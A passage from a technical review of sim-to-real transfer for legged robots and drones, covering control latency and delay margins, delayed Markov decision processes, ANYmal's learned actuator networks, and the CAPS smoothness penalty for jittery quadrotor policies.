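A response of that size sustains the oscillation if it arrives exactly in step. Damping prevents this by shifting the torque forward in the cycle by an angle φ = arctan(kd · ω_c / kp), known as the phase margin. A delay of T seconds shifts the torque back by ω_c · T. The two shifts cancel when ω_c · T = φ, so the delay margin is φ / ω_c, with φ in radians.

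| | kp = 50, kd = 2 | kp = 500, kd = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover frequency ω_c | 27.2 rad/s (4.3 Hz) | 201.5 rad/s (32 Hz) |
| Phase margin φ | 0.827 rad (47°) | 1.447 rad (83°) |
| Delay margin φ / ω_c | 30 ms | 7 ms |

Without delay, both joints are stable. The stiff joint moves to a new target without overshooting, while the soft one overshoots by about 21%, so someone tuning the gains in a simulator with instant feedback would probably choose the stiff one.

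With a delay of 17 ms, the middle of the range measured for Minitaur's policy, the soft joint still settles, losing about four fifths of its swing each cycle. The stiff joint oscillates about 16 times a second, and its swings grow more than tenfold each cycle until the motor reaches its torque limit. Changing the damping can't stabilize it, because at a stiffness of 500 even the best value of kd raises the delay margin only to about 10.5 ms.

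The stiff gains would work on Minitaur's microcontroller, where the delay is only 3 ms, but a policy can recreate the problem in the slower loop. If it reads the joint angles and moves its targets strongly against every error, it makes the joint stiffer, but its corrections arrive 15 to 19 ms late. Tan and colleagues describe the typical result on hardware: a policy that was stable in simulation starts to oscillate, diverges and finally fails.

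A robot's tolerance for delay depends on how it moves. *LoComposition* (2026) compares two quadruped policies trained without delay. One always kept at least one foot on the ground, while the other spent 22 to 26% of the time in the air. When the simulator delayed their actions by 20 ms, the grounded policy's average velocity error rose from 0.19 to 0.26 and the airborne policy's from 0.17 to 0.47. In one run on rough terrain, the airborne policy tipped over after about five seconds. It had climbed harder terrain than the grounded policy in simulation, but it transferred worse to the real robot.

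### Three groups of trotting policies

Tan and colleagues used trotting to test whether their new simulator was responsible for the successful transfer. The trot came from a fixed pattern of sine waves, to which the policy added corrections of up to 0.25 rad. With the pattern alone, the real robot immediately lost its balance and sat down on its rear legs, so a successful trot depended on the policy's corrections.

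The team trained three groups of 100 policies, varying the random seeds and learning settings within each group. The first group used the original simulator. The second added random pushes of 130 to 220 N during training to make the policies more robust. The third used the new motor model and latency together with the pushes. From each group, the team chose the three policies with the highest simulated scores and ran each three times on the robot.

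All the chosen policies did well in simulation. On the robot, the first two groups performed poorly, while the third scored about as well as it had in simulation. Since the second and third groups differed only in the simulator, the comparison shows that pushes could not make up for the missing delay and the wrong motor. The team also reports that policies failed on the robot if either the motor model or the latency was missing, but gives no scores for those cases.

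The nine runs in each group came from only three policies, so they are weaker evidence than the number suggests. Choosing policies by simulated score may also have hurt the first two groups. Muratore and colleagues' result on optimization bias implies that the best of 100 scores from a flawed simulator is likely to be an overestimate. But engineers normally choose policies this way, so the comparison is still relevant to practice.

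The most successful policies observed only the body's roll and pitch and how fast each was changing. Adding the eight motor angles improved scores in simulation but worsened them on the robot. Tan and colleagues think the extra observations made the real robot more likely to meet situations unlike those in training. Latency could be another reason, because a policy that doesn't observe the motor angles leaves joint feedback entirely to the microcontroller, which has a 3 ms delay.

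The original simulator's idealized motor made high gains look safe, but it also seems to have prevented fast movement. Training for speed and low energy use in that simulator produced only a slow walk. In the new simulator, most training runs produced a gallop, which reached 1.34 m/s in simulation and 1.18 m/s on the robot. The team suspected that Bullet's motor was overdamped, which would fit the calculation above, in which the joint approaches its target gradually at any gain.

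This looks like mismatch by the retraining test described earlier, because correcting the simulator led to a faster gait. However, the team changed the motor and the latency together, so the test can't separate their effects. Latency alone might have lowered the achievable score while the more responsive motor raised it by more.

*How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020), identifies actuator dynamics and missing latency as the main causes of error in simulated legged robots. The review bases this on many experiments, but it shares an author with the Minitaur study and acknowledges that the field had no consensus on which errors matter most. ANYmal's developers addressed both problems in 2019 with an actuator network, which learned the motor's response from data.

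### Why the latest reading is not enough

Reinforcement learning normally assumes a Markov decision process, in which the present state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of what happens next, so a policy can ignore the past. Under delay, the policy sees an old state, and identical readings can require opposite commands.

The 1 kg mass from the previous section shows why. Suppose its position and velocity readings arrive 20 ms late, and the latest reading shows it at rest on its target. If the controller has been pushing forward with 1 N since that reading was taken, the mass is now moving forward at 0.02 m/s and needs a backward push. If the controller has been pushing backward, the mass needs a forward push. The reading is the same in both cases, so the controller can tell them apart only by using its recent commands.

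The remedy is to give the policy those commands. For a delay of Δ time steps, the input becomes

x_t = (s_{t−Δ}, a_{t−Δ}, …, a_{t−1})

which is the last observed state followed by every action taken since. A policy that has learned how the robot moves can start from the old state, work through the listed actions and arrive at an estimate of the present state. For the frictionless mass the estimate is exact, so a controller with this input can stop the mass on its target, whereas one using only the old reading keeps swinging around it.

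Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003) proved in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* that a decision process with constant or random delays can be converted into one without delays that differs only in its larger set of states. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* that an optimal policy for the converted process is also optimal for the delayed one. Ordinary learning algorithms can therefore work on the delayed problem once they have the right input.

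The conversion recovers information, but it doesn't remove the delay. If someone kicks the robot, the policy can't respond until the sensors report the kick, because the past commands contain no information about it. The best policy under delay may therefore still score lower than the best policy without delay, even with the complete history.

The theory also explains why Minitaur's simulator could put the whole round-trip delay on the observations, although part of it occurs on the way to the motor. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that delays in observing and in acting have equivalent effects and add up, and *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) states the equivalence for constant delays. But the equivalence applies to one feedback loop at a time. Minitaur's 3 ms and 17 ms loops share a motor, and moving delay from one to the other would change the robot's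 behavior.

Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same reasoning to the time a policy needs to compute. In their framework, the robot carries out the previous action while the policy spends exactly one time step choosing the next, which is mathematically a constant one-step delay. What follows therefore depends on the action in progress as well as the state.

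They then tested SAC on simulated benchmark robots, training it eight times on each. SAC did worse with the one-step delay than without it, even though it received the action in progress. SAC learns to estimate the value of each action, and in the delayed task an action has no effect until the following step. SAC had to learn this from data, although the designers already knew it.

Ramstedt and Pal built the known delay into a modified algorithm, which learned faster than SAC under the delay and reached higher scores. On four of the six robots, it also beat SAC running without the delay. Because the new algorithm also used a different network design, this result doesn't show that delay helps. The weakness they found affects algorithms that estimate action values, whereas PPO, which trained Minitaur, estimates only the values of states.

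Longer delays can be much more damaging. Ibarz and colleagues found that SAC and QT-Opt, a related algorithm for grasping, learned well in simulation without latency but failed as latency increased. They recommend adding a window of recent observations and actions to the input of algorithms that don't learn a model of the robot. They found that this worked as well as a recurrent network, which has its own memory, and was simpler to train.

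A neural network can process a window of past commands with little extra computation. Three past commands for Minitaur's eight motors would add 24 numbers to the input. The Minitaur policy with a four-number input had no such window, so it could not work out the robot's present state from its recent commands. It had to learn reactions that remained stable when delayed.

### One measured delay or a range of delays

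A designer who has measured the latency can train with that value or with a range around it. A range protects against measurement errors and varying delays, but a policy that reacts only to the latest reading then has to stay stable at the longest delay in the range.

With the best possible damping, the example joint can have a stiffness of up to about 190 Nm/rad at a delay of 17 ms, but only about 34 Nm/rad at 40 ms. Training over Minitaur's full latency range could therefore push a policy toward much softer feedback than the measured delay requires. Tan and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they randomized all ten settings. The policies behaved more consistently across simulated conditions but scored lower on average. On the robot, randomization still improved the results, and with four observations all nine runs stayed upright to the end and covered more than three meters. Because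 the settings varied together, we can't tell how much the latency range contributed.

These stiffness limits apply to a controller that responds directly to old readings. A policy with a history of its commands can predict the present state and respond to that, which allows stiffer feedback if the prediction is accurate. If the delay stays constant during an episode, the policy may also be able to infer it by comparing its commands with the movements that followed.

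Groups working in 2025 and 2026 have mostly chosen ranges of delays. *QuadKAN* (2025), a study of quadruped control, handles readings of the robot's own body almost as the Minitaur team did, drawing one delay per episode and interpolating between stored readings. For camera images, it instead selects frames at random from a buffer of recent ones. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) draws an actuator delay of up to two simulation steps for the two-legged robot Bolt. It describes randomized delay and joint friction as the two indispensable settings for transfer.

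Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, used a different method to measure the delay in a robot hand. They moved all 16 joints back and forth for 30 seconds at gradually changing frequencies, replayed the commands in a simulator without delay, and found the time shift that best aligned the two movements. The total lag was 17.5 ms, about the same as on Minitaur. Readings were 4.9 ms old when the policy used them, and actuation accounted for the other 12.6 ms. Adding the delays to the simulator reduced its typical joint-angle error from 1.14 to 0.45 degrees.

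For training, they chose ranges well beyond these values, as did the developers of the humanoid in *Booster Gym*:

| Robot and signal | Measured delay | Range in training |
|---|---|---|
| Minitaur, policy loop | 15–19 ms | 0–40 ms |
| Booster humanoid, command to movement | 9–12 ms | 0–20 ms |
| Robot hand, actuation | 12.6 ms | 0–33 ms |
| Robot hand, joint readings | 4.9 ms | 0–50 ms |

All four ranges start at zero delay, which none of these robots can achieve. The choice of upper limit matters more than the inclusion of zero, which probably does little harm because feedback that is stable at a long delay is often stable at a short one too.

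How often the delay changes also matters. Minitaur's simulator kept one latency for a whole episode, while the hand's simulator drew a new actuation delay at every step and sometimes dropped a command. A policy can't predict delays that change this often, so it has to tolerate them. The hand's policy also received half a second of past joint positions and its last action. The real hand reached 95.2% of its goals with motion capture tracking the object, but that result reflects the whole system and can't be credited to the delay settings.

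Some recent projects use a fixed value for at least part of the delay. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air--Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) delays the observations of a balancing robot with wheels and propellers by one control step and adds a further delay to the wheel commands. Weddington and colleagues modeled the Mini Pupper 2's long delay by its average value and used a network that keeps track of time. The network learned a self-sustaining walking rhythm, which depends less on timely sensor readings, and the gait withstood an additional 320 ms of latency.

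Lee and colleagues turned a random delay into a fixed one by holding every observation until it reaches the maximum possible age, so the policy needs a history of fixed length. On simulated benchmarks with maximum delays of 5, 10 and 20 steps, their controller performed almost exactly as well as one facing a constant delay of the maximum length. But the method delays every observation by the maximum. If Minitaur's latency really ranged up to 40 ms, this would more than double the usual delay of 15 to 19 ms.

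If a robot's delay is steady, it is probably better to start by simulating the measured delay with a modest margin and giving the policy a history of recent actions. A wide range of delays makes more sense when the delay fluctuates or nobody has measured it.

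## ANYmal, 2019: a network that stands in for the motor

Minitaur's motors could be modeled well enough with a few equations and two latency figures, but no single delay describes ANYmal's spring-driven joints. So Hwangbo and colleagues recorded the real joints and trained a small neural network to imitate them. They used this *actuator network* in place of the motor in the simulator while training a second network, the policy, to walk.

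### Why the drives resisted equations

ANYmal weighs about 32 kg and has three joints per leg. At each joint, a PD controller outputs a torque, a second controller turns that torque into a desired current, and a third turns the current into voltages on the motor's windings. The torque applied to the joint comes only from the deflection of a spring.

Several of these stages have an internal state that the policy's software cannot read. For example, the second controller accumulates past errors, and the spring between the rotor and the joint lets them turn at different speeds. Two joints with the same angle, velocity and command may therefore produce different torques.

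The spring also makes the response time depend on the torque. To produce a torque τ, the motor has to deflect a spring of stiffness k_s by an angle of τ/k_s. If the motor can wind the spring no faster than a speed Ω, this takes at least

t = τ / (k_s · Ω)

With an invented stiffness of 300 Nm/rad and a speed of 12 rad/s, the highest joint speed in the ANYmal experiments, a torque change of 3 Nm takes at least 0.8 ms and a change of 30 Nm takes at least 8 ms. A simulator with one fixed delay would be wrong for at least one of these changes.

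Gehring and colleagues had already tried to model this kind of drive with equations. Their model had nearly one hundred parameters, which engineers had to estimate from experiments or copy from data sheets and assume were correct. Hwangbo and colleagues estimate that building such a model for ANYmal takes at least three weeks, even with a similar published model to start from.

### Six numbers in, one torque out

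The actuator network relies on the assumption that a joint's recent motion reveals enough about the hidden states. Hwangbo and colleagues argue that if it didn't, the same readings would not be enough to control the robot properly either.

For each joint, the network receives the position error e = q* − q and the joint velocity q̇ at three moments: now, 10 ms ago and 20 ms ago. From these six numbers it predicts the present torque:

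τ̂(t) = f( e(t), e(t − 10 ms), e(t − 20 ms), q̇(t), q̇(t − 10 ms), q̇(t − 20 ms) )

The function f is a feed-forward network with three hidden layers of 32 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through the softsign function, x/(1 + |x|), a smooth curve that stays between −1 and 1. A final unit combines the last layer's outputs into a torque. The network has 2,369 adjustable parameters, more than twenty times as many as the analytical model, but training fits them all at once from recorded data.

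The network does not take the joint's absolute angle as an input because the drive works the same way at every angle. It also takes no input from the other joints, which is reasonable for separate electric drives. Hwangbo and colleagues warn that this may not be reasonable for hydraulic joints that share one pressure reservoir, because moving one joint can affect the others.

The history has to reach back further than all the communication delays and the mechanical response time combined. Widely spaced readings can miss dynamics faster than about 100 Hz, but spacing them closely makes the network slower and more likely to overfit, or fit quirks of the training data that do not recur. The team tuned the spacing using errors on data held back from training, and says this often takes less than a day.

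The actuator network also had to be fast, because the simulator computes new torques at every time step. With the softsign activation function, evaluating all 12 joints took 12.2 microseconds. A version with the more common tanh function was about as accurate but took 31.6 microseconds. Even with softsign, the network used about half of the simulator's computing time.

### Four minutes of data

To collect training data, the team made ANYmal move its feet along sine waves with amplitudes of 5 to 10 cm and frequencies of 1 to 25 Hz. The feet repeatedly struck and left the ground, roughly as in walking, and people disturbed the robot by hand. The robot recorded position errors, velocities and torques 400 times a second. Because its 12 drives are identical, the team could use data from every joint, and collected more than a million samples in under four minutes. They used about 90% for training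 and the rest for validation.

The spring in each drive made the motor hard to model, but it also made it easy to collect torque data for training the network. Each drive has two angle sensors that measure the joint's position and the spring's deflection, and the deflection gives the torque.

Hwangbo and colleagues used a range of up to 25 Hz, even though the robot takes only a few steps a second. They found that networks trained on a narrower range produced unnatural oscillations in the simulator, even while the policy was still training. They don't explain why, but it's probably because of the way the network's errors feed back into its own inputs.

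When a joint moves slowly, readings taken 10 ms apart are nearly equal, so many different weightings of them fit the data equally well. Those weightings give very different torques once the readings change quickly. A torque in the direction of motion adds energy to the joint at a rate of τ · q̇. If the network's prediction at high frequency contains even a small torque of this kind, and nothing else removes the energy, a slight vibration grows. The larger vibration then becomes the network's next input, which is even further from its training data.

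A learned motor can therefore also behave unphysically in ways that a policy can exploit. The reward penalized abrupt changes in torque, which helped prevent this by keeping policies away from fast motions. The team says this penalty partly made up for the high-frequency dynamics that the widely spaced history could miss.

### The network in the simulation loop

During policy training, the simulator repeats four steps:

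1. The physics engine applies the 12 joint torques and computes how the robot moves.
2. The simulator adds the new position errors and velocities to a short history for each joint.
3. The policy reads the robot's state and the joint history, then issues 12 target angles.
4. The actuator network converts the targets and the history into 12 torques for the physics engine.

The actuator network covers everything between the target angle and the joint torque, including the PD controller, the other two controllers, the motor, the gearbox, the spring and the delays between them. Equations still describe the rigid legs and their contact with the ground, both of which roboticists can model well.

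The policy is a separate network with two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. It also receives joint readings from 10 and 20 ms earlier, so it can in principle estimate what the drives are about to do. Hwangbo and colleagues found this history essential for learning to walk. They guessed that it helps the policy detect when a foot touches the ground.

### Torque errors

To test the network, the team gave it recorded joint motions and compared its predictions with the measured torques. They did the same for an ideal motor.

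| Source of the recorded motion | Error of the actuator network | Error of the ideal motor |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back data from the sine-wave motions | 0.74 Nm | 3.55 Nm |
| The robot walking and running under trained policies | 0.97 Nm | 5.74 Nm |

The robot measures torque with a resolution of 0.2 Nm, so no model could be expected to reach zero error. The results for trained policies matter more, because the policies moved in ways that were not in the training data. The network's error rose by about 30% on those motions but was still only a sixth of the ideal motor's. The ideal motor's error of 5.74 Nm is very large, given that the average torque in one walking test was 8.23 Nm.

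These figures show that the ideal motor model was badly wrong, but not why, because the model leaves out delay, limited bandwidth, friction and the spring all at once. They also come from recorded motion, so they don't measure how each torque error in a simulation changes the next movement.

### Two policies that could not take a step

In the central experiment, Hwangbo and colleagues compared the actuator network with two alternatives, an ideal motor and an analytical model. They trained a policy with each, using otherwise the same procedure. The analytical model included several sources of delay, ran the actual controller code from ANYmal's drives, and took its physical parameters from experiments and design files. The team spent more than a week adjusting its latency, damping and friction by hand to bring the predicted torques closer to the data, without much success.

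On the robot, both policies shook the limbs violently, and neither completed a step before falling.

Because the training was otherwise identical, the motor model must have made the difference. Training used 30 versions of the robot's body, with link masses varied by up to 15%, and added strong noise to the joint velocities, but these precautions did not compensate for a poor motor model. Random pushes during training had similarly failed to compensate for a wrong motor model in Minitaur.

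Hwangbo and colleagues say only that the shaking was "probably" due to delays that the models did not represent properly. They did not add delay, limited bandwidth and friction to the ideal motor one at a time, so the experiment can't show which omission caused the shaking. It also doesn't show whether an ideal motor with a wide range of random delays would have been enough.

The analytical model's failure suggests that modeling delays only approximately is not enough. The team argues that hand-tuned latencies cannot easily match a drive whose response time changes with the size of the movement, but another part of the model may have been wrong instead. The paper gives no torque error for the analytical model, so we don't know how accurate a model has to be before a policy will transfer. The result doesn't count against analytical models in general, since Minitaur's analytical model worked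 on a simpler drive.

It is also unclear whether the ideal-motor policy was exploiting its simulator or was only mismatched to the robot. The reward makes deliberate chattering unlikely, because it penalized the squares of the torque, the joint speed and the change in torque from one step to the next. With the published coefficients at full strength, a single joint whose torque flipped between +1 and −1 Nm at every step would incur a penalty equal to about 80% of the maximum reward for matching the commanded linear velocity.

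The joint gains suggest how a mismatch might have arisen. ANYmal's PD controllers had a stiffness of 50 Nm/rad and a damping of only 0.1 Nm·s/rad. For the example joint in the Minitaur section, with an inertia of 0.1 kg·m² and no friction, these gains give a delay margin of 2 ms. When damping is this weak, the margin is roughly kd/kp, whatever the inertia. With an ideal motor the joint is stable, but its swings lose only about 13% of their amplitude per cycle.

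On the real robot, friction in the gearbox presumably supplies much of the missing damping. If a simulated joint has no friction, the policy has to supply the damping itself by moving the target angle against the joint's motion. This works when torque arrives instantly, but ANYmal's drives would delay the corrections, which could then amplify the oscillation and make the robot shake, even though shaking was never rewarded.

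This account is only a possibility, and it does not rule out exploitation. The paper does not report the simulated scores needed to tell the two apart.

### Walking, running and getting up

With the actuator network, the walking policy followed joystick commands for five minutes without failing. In a separate 30-second test with random commands, its average velocity error was 0.143 m/s, compared with 0.231 m/s for the best existing ANYmal controller, which engineers had designed from physical models. The learned policy also used less torque (8.23 Nm against 11.7 Nm on average) and less mechanical power (78.1 W against 97.3 W).

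A second policy, trained for speed, reached 1.58 m/s in simulation and 1.5 m/s on the robot, beating ANYmal's previous record of 1.2 m/s. It used the drives' full torque of 40 Nm and full speed of 12 rad/s, which the real motors could deliver as the simulated ones had. Commands that push a motor to its limits are therefore not necessarily a sign that a policy is exploiting the simulator.

A third policy learned to get up after a fall. It succeeded on its first attempt on the hardware, and after the team relaxed the limits on joint speed, its success rate rose to 100% across nine starting positions, one of them almost upside down. Getting up involves many contacts between the legs, the body and the ground, so this test depended on the contact model as well as the motor.

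Policies that performed similarly in simulation could perform very differently on the robot if their networks used different activation functions. Hwangbo and colleagues suggest that functions without an upper limit can produce enormous commands when the robot enters an unfamiliar state. They used tanh, which is bounded and gave gentler reactions to disturbances.

The policies kept working for more than three months as the hardware wore and changed. The changes included about 2 kg of extra equipment and a new drive with a spring three times as stiff. A policy can therefore tolerate some error in its motor model, which makes the complete failure of the analytical model harder to explain. The analytical model's errors were presumably larger than those caused by the new spring, or more destabilizing.

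### Later versions on ANYmal

The next major ANYmal project used the same approach on rough ground. For *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020), the team trained a policy in a simulator with a learned model of the joint controllers, then ran it on the robot without further training. The policy again received the joint errors and velocities from 10 and 20 ms earlier, the same history that the motor model used. The paper says this lets the policy "exploit the actuator dynamics". Exploiting them was harmless here because the dynamics came from the real motor and the advantage carried over to the robot.

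Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor. This cut training to under four minutes for flat ground and about twenty for rough ground. Their actuator network for a newer model, ANYmal C, was an LSTM, a type of network with memory, so it needed only the current readings as input. The policy no longer received the joint history, and giving it a memory brought no improvement.

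The actuator network also limited simulation speed. Longer time steps would have reduced computation, and the physics engine could have handled them, but the network became unstable with steps longer than 5 ms. Rudin and colleagues therefore had to run four simulation steps for every policy command.

The 2019 network includes the PD controller, so changing the controller's gains requires a new network. Bohez, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2022), in *Imitate and Repurpose*, avoided this by splitting the motor model in two. They used known equations to compute the torque that the joint controller would command, then a network to predict the torque that the drive would deliver. The network also predicted the motor current, and its inputs included the motor's temperature and the battery voltage. The split let the team change gains, or even the type of control, without retraining the network.

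They recorded half an hour of robot data and divided it by joint, using ten of the twelve drives for training, one for validation and one for testing. The average torque error was 0.50 Nm on the training drives and 0.54 Nm on the test drive, so what the network learned also applied to a drive outside its training data. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019 because the motions, gains and inputs were different.

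With an accurate motor model, researchers still had to discourage jerky commands. Bohez and colleagues penalized the predicted current while their policies learned to copy recorded dog movements, and found that this helped suppress high-frequency motion. On the robot, they also smoothed the path between successive target angles to avoid exciting the drives' internal dynamics.

### Other robots and other motors

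Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, trained an actuator network for the Unitree Go1, a commercial quadruped. They also measured a latency of about 20 ms and added it to the simulator as a constant delay on the policy's commands. The network learned to predict a joint's torque from its position error, while the separate delay presumably covered latency elsewhere in the control loop. Bohez and colleagues also kept a separate delay, averaging 5 ms, for sensor readings. An actuator network can reproduce only the delays between the signals in its training data, so a designer has to know where in the loop those signals were recorded.

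Margolis and Agrawal preferred to measure the motor and the delay rather than randomize them widely, because unnecessary randomization can make a policy too cautious. They still penalized abrupt changes in the commands.

Many newer robots have less need for a learned motor model. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, explain that springs after the gearbox limit a joint's bandwidth. Most newer legged robots instead use strong motors with low gear ratios and no springs, and can control torque directly through the motor current. These motors are more like Minitaur's than ANYmal's. Rudin and colleagues removed the actuator network when they trained a simulated Unitree A1, though they did not test that policy on a real A1.

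The method has spread slowly beyond quadrupeds, according to Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks*. One obstacle is that the original method needs measured torques, which many robots cannot supply. They replaced torque measurements with joint positions. Their network proposes a torque, a simulator computes where the joints would be one time step later, and training reduces the difference from the recorded positions. The two kinds of error are related by

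q(t+1) − q̂(t+1) = Δt² · M⁻¹ · (τ − τ̂)

where the hats mark predictions, Δt is the time step and M is the mass matrix, which describes the inertia of the whole arm. A position error therefore shows the training algorithm how to correct the torque.

They tested the method on a four-jointed arm driven by pneumatic muscles and tendons, which are even harder to describe with equations than ANYmal's springs. Using about 1.4 hours of recorded motion, they trained policies in simulation that let the real arm play table tennis and catch a ball in a cup.

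Schneider and colleagues also guarded against policies that exploit errors in the learned motor. They trained five actuator networks on the same data, and the simulator used one at random at every step. The networks should give similar torques where data are plentiful, but they give different torques where data are sparse, so a policy cannot rely on a peculiarity of any one network.

Hwangbo has since returned to analytical models for hydraulic legs. He co-authored *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which uses one to train a walking policy for a robot weighing more than 300 kg. The robot's hydraulic cylinders are interconnected, the kind of coupling that the 2019 paper had named as a difficulty for separate joint models.

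It is less clear whether ANYmal projects in 2025 and 2026 still use actuator networks. *MTAC* (2024) used pre-trained networks for a simulated ANYmal C. The ANYmal D in *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) still had series elastic actuators, the type of drive that had prompted the method. Each of its 12 actuators could produce 85 Nm, about twice the torque available in 2019.

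## Quadrotors and small humanoids: jerky commands that wear out hardware

The ANYmal policy trained with an ideal motor fell within a single step, so the problem was obvious. A policy that sends jerky commands can also do its job on a real machine but overheat the motors. A research group at Boston University had this problem with NF1, a racing quadrotor (a drone with four propellers).

In the Neuroflight project, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks in simulation to fly the NF1 drone. Each network compared the rotation rates the pilot requested with the measured rates and set the four motor commands. Of dozens of trained networks, only one was controllable on the real drone. In *How to Train your Quadrotor*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) flew that network again and compared it with a tuned PID controller, which is a PD controller that also reacts to accumulated error. The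 two followed the pilot's commands about equally well, but the network's motor commands oscillated strongly at about 330 Hz. The drone drew an average of 22.87 A under the network and 8.07 A under the PID controller. The motors overheated, and the team had to limit its tests to prevent hardware failures.

The team documented overheating in this case but stopped before anything broke. They also describe excessive motor wear, though they measured current and command frequencies rather than temperature or wear. For hardware failures, they cite other researchers, including Mahmood and colleagues, who tested learning algorithms on physical robots in 2018. If a robot damages itself while learning on real hardware, an idealized simulated motor can't be the cause.

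Later work on smooth control often treats damage as a risk to avoid. In *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*, Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024) warn that oscillating commands can damage actuators. They report no broken parts, but they did not run one handstand policy on their real quadruped because they expected large oscillations.

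### Why torque that averages zero still produces heat

A motor winding with resistance R turns electrical power into heat at a rate of R · i², where i is the current. Split the current into its average, ī, and a ripple, ĩ, that averages zero. The average heating rate is then

P = R · (ī² + mean of ĩ²)

because the cross term, 2 · ī · ĩ, averages zero. Torque is roughly proportional to current, so the ripple adds nothing to the average torque, but it always adds heat.

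Suppose a motor needs a steady 5 A, and a jittery policy makes the current alternate between 15 A and −5 A. The average torque is the same, but the heating rate rises fivefold, from 25R to 125R, where R is the winding resistance. A motor that keeps switching between full forward and full reverse torque heats up as much as one that holds full torque in one direction, even though its average torque is zero.

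The robot's heavy body averages out rapid switching, as Seyde and colleagues suggested, so the shaking may hardly affect the reward. But the switching still heats the motor's winding, because heating depends on the square of the current. An ideal actuator has no winding, so the shaking has no downside in simulation unless the designer adds a penalty.

Motor lag reduces heating only if the current itself lags. In the first section's example of a torque command flipping at 50 Hz, a 10 ms lag left only a small ripple at the joint. If that lag came from the electrical circuit, the current would shrink too, and resistive heating would fall to about 8% of its lag-free value. If it came from a spring behind the motor, the current would still swing fully in both directions and heat the winding just as much as without the lag. Many drives control their current with very little delay, so a mechanical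 filter at the joint can hide a thermal problem in the motor.

A quadrotor also loses energy because its motors must repeatedly speed up and slow down the propellers. The 22.87 A includes both this loss and the heating of the windings, so it doesn't show how hot the motors became.

### A penalty on the policy itself

The same group developed a training method to remove the jitter. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, call it Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness, or CAPS. It subtracts two terms from the quantity J that the learning algorithm normally maximizes:

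J_CAPS = J − λ_T · L_T − λ_S · L_S

L_T = ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖

L_S = ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄)‖, with s̄ drawn from a normal distribution around s_t

Here π(s) is the policy's command in state s, and the double bars give the distance between two commands. The temporal term, L_T, grows when successive commands differ. The spatial term, L_S, grows when the policy gives different commands in similar states. To compute L_S, the algorithm adds random noise to the state, scaled to match the expected sensor error. The weights λ_T and λ_S set the strength of each term.

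The temporal term alone may not be enough. Suppose a policy multiplies its input by 50. In a simulator without sensor noise, the input changes by 0.001 per step, so the command changes by only 0.05. On the robot, sensor noise of 0.01 makes the command jump by 0.5. The spatial term penalizes this steep response during training, even if the simulator never produces such noise.

A smoothness penalty in the reward works less directly. The simulator subtracts it from the score, the algorithm learns to estimate future scores, and those estimates guide changes to the policy. The CAPS terms are formulas in the network's own outputs, so the algorithm can calculate how to change each weight to reduce them without estimating anything about the future. With CAPS, the policy also doesn't need to observe its previous command, whereas a reward penalty on changes depends on that command.

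Reward penalties have an advantage too. They account for an action's later effects, so they can teach a robot to move in ways that need fewer sudden corrections. The CAPS terms take the visited states as given and make the commands in those states more alike. Neither kind of penalty sets a hard limit, so a policy may still produce jerky commands if the task rewards them enough.

### From a one-number task to real flights

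Mysore and colleagues first tested CAPS on a task with no motors. The policy's input is the difference between a number and its goal, and its action is added to the number at the next step, so the ideal action equals the difference. The learning algorithms instead produced nearly two-valued policies that kept oscillating around the goal. CAPS brought the policies much closer to the ideal straight line. Full-sized actions are not optimal in this task, so extreme commands can come from incomplete learning as well as from tasks where they are optimal.

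For harder tasks, the team needed a way to measure smoothness. They used a Fourier transform, which splits the command signal into sine waves of different frequencies, and calculated

Sm = 2/(n · f_s) · Σ M_i · f_i

where M_i is the amplitude at frequency f_i, n the number of frequencies and f_s the sampling rate. Large, fast oscillations give a high score. The scores only allow comparisons within one task, because some tasks need faster commands than others. Researchers still use measures of this kind, for example in *DAMPER* (2026), a comparison of CAPS and later methods on simulated robots.

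The team then trained 11 policies for each combination of four simulated tasks and four learning algorithms. CAPS lowered the average Sm in all 16 cases. With one algorithm on the pendulum task, Sm fell from 0.0439 to 0.0059, while the average reward dropped from −153 to −173 because the policy took longer to reach its goal. On the simulated Ant, average rewards rose with all four algorithms, although results varied widely between runs.

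For the drone, they used the same learning algorithm and network design as Neuroflight but reduced the reward to tracking error and a minimum thrust. All ten policies trained with CAPS could fly. The table also includes the policies from *How to Train your Quadrotor*, which learned smoothness through the reward.

| Controller on the real drone | Tracking error (deg/s) | Current (A) | Sm × 1,000 |
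|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
| Temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS, both terms | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |
| Smoothness in the reward | 4.20 | 5.86 | not given |

CAPS reduced the current by 79% compared with Neuroflight, and the team based its claim of an almost 80% cut in power on this figure. The reward also differed between the two, so the two terms CAPS adds may not account for the whole saving. In simulation, the team compared policies with and without CAPS on the same simple reward. CAPS greatly reduced motor oscillation while tracking stayed similar, but the team flew only the CAPS policies.

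### Was the drone exploiting its simulator?

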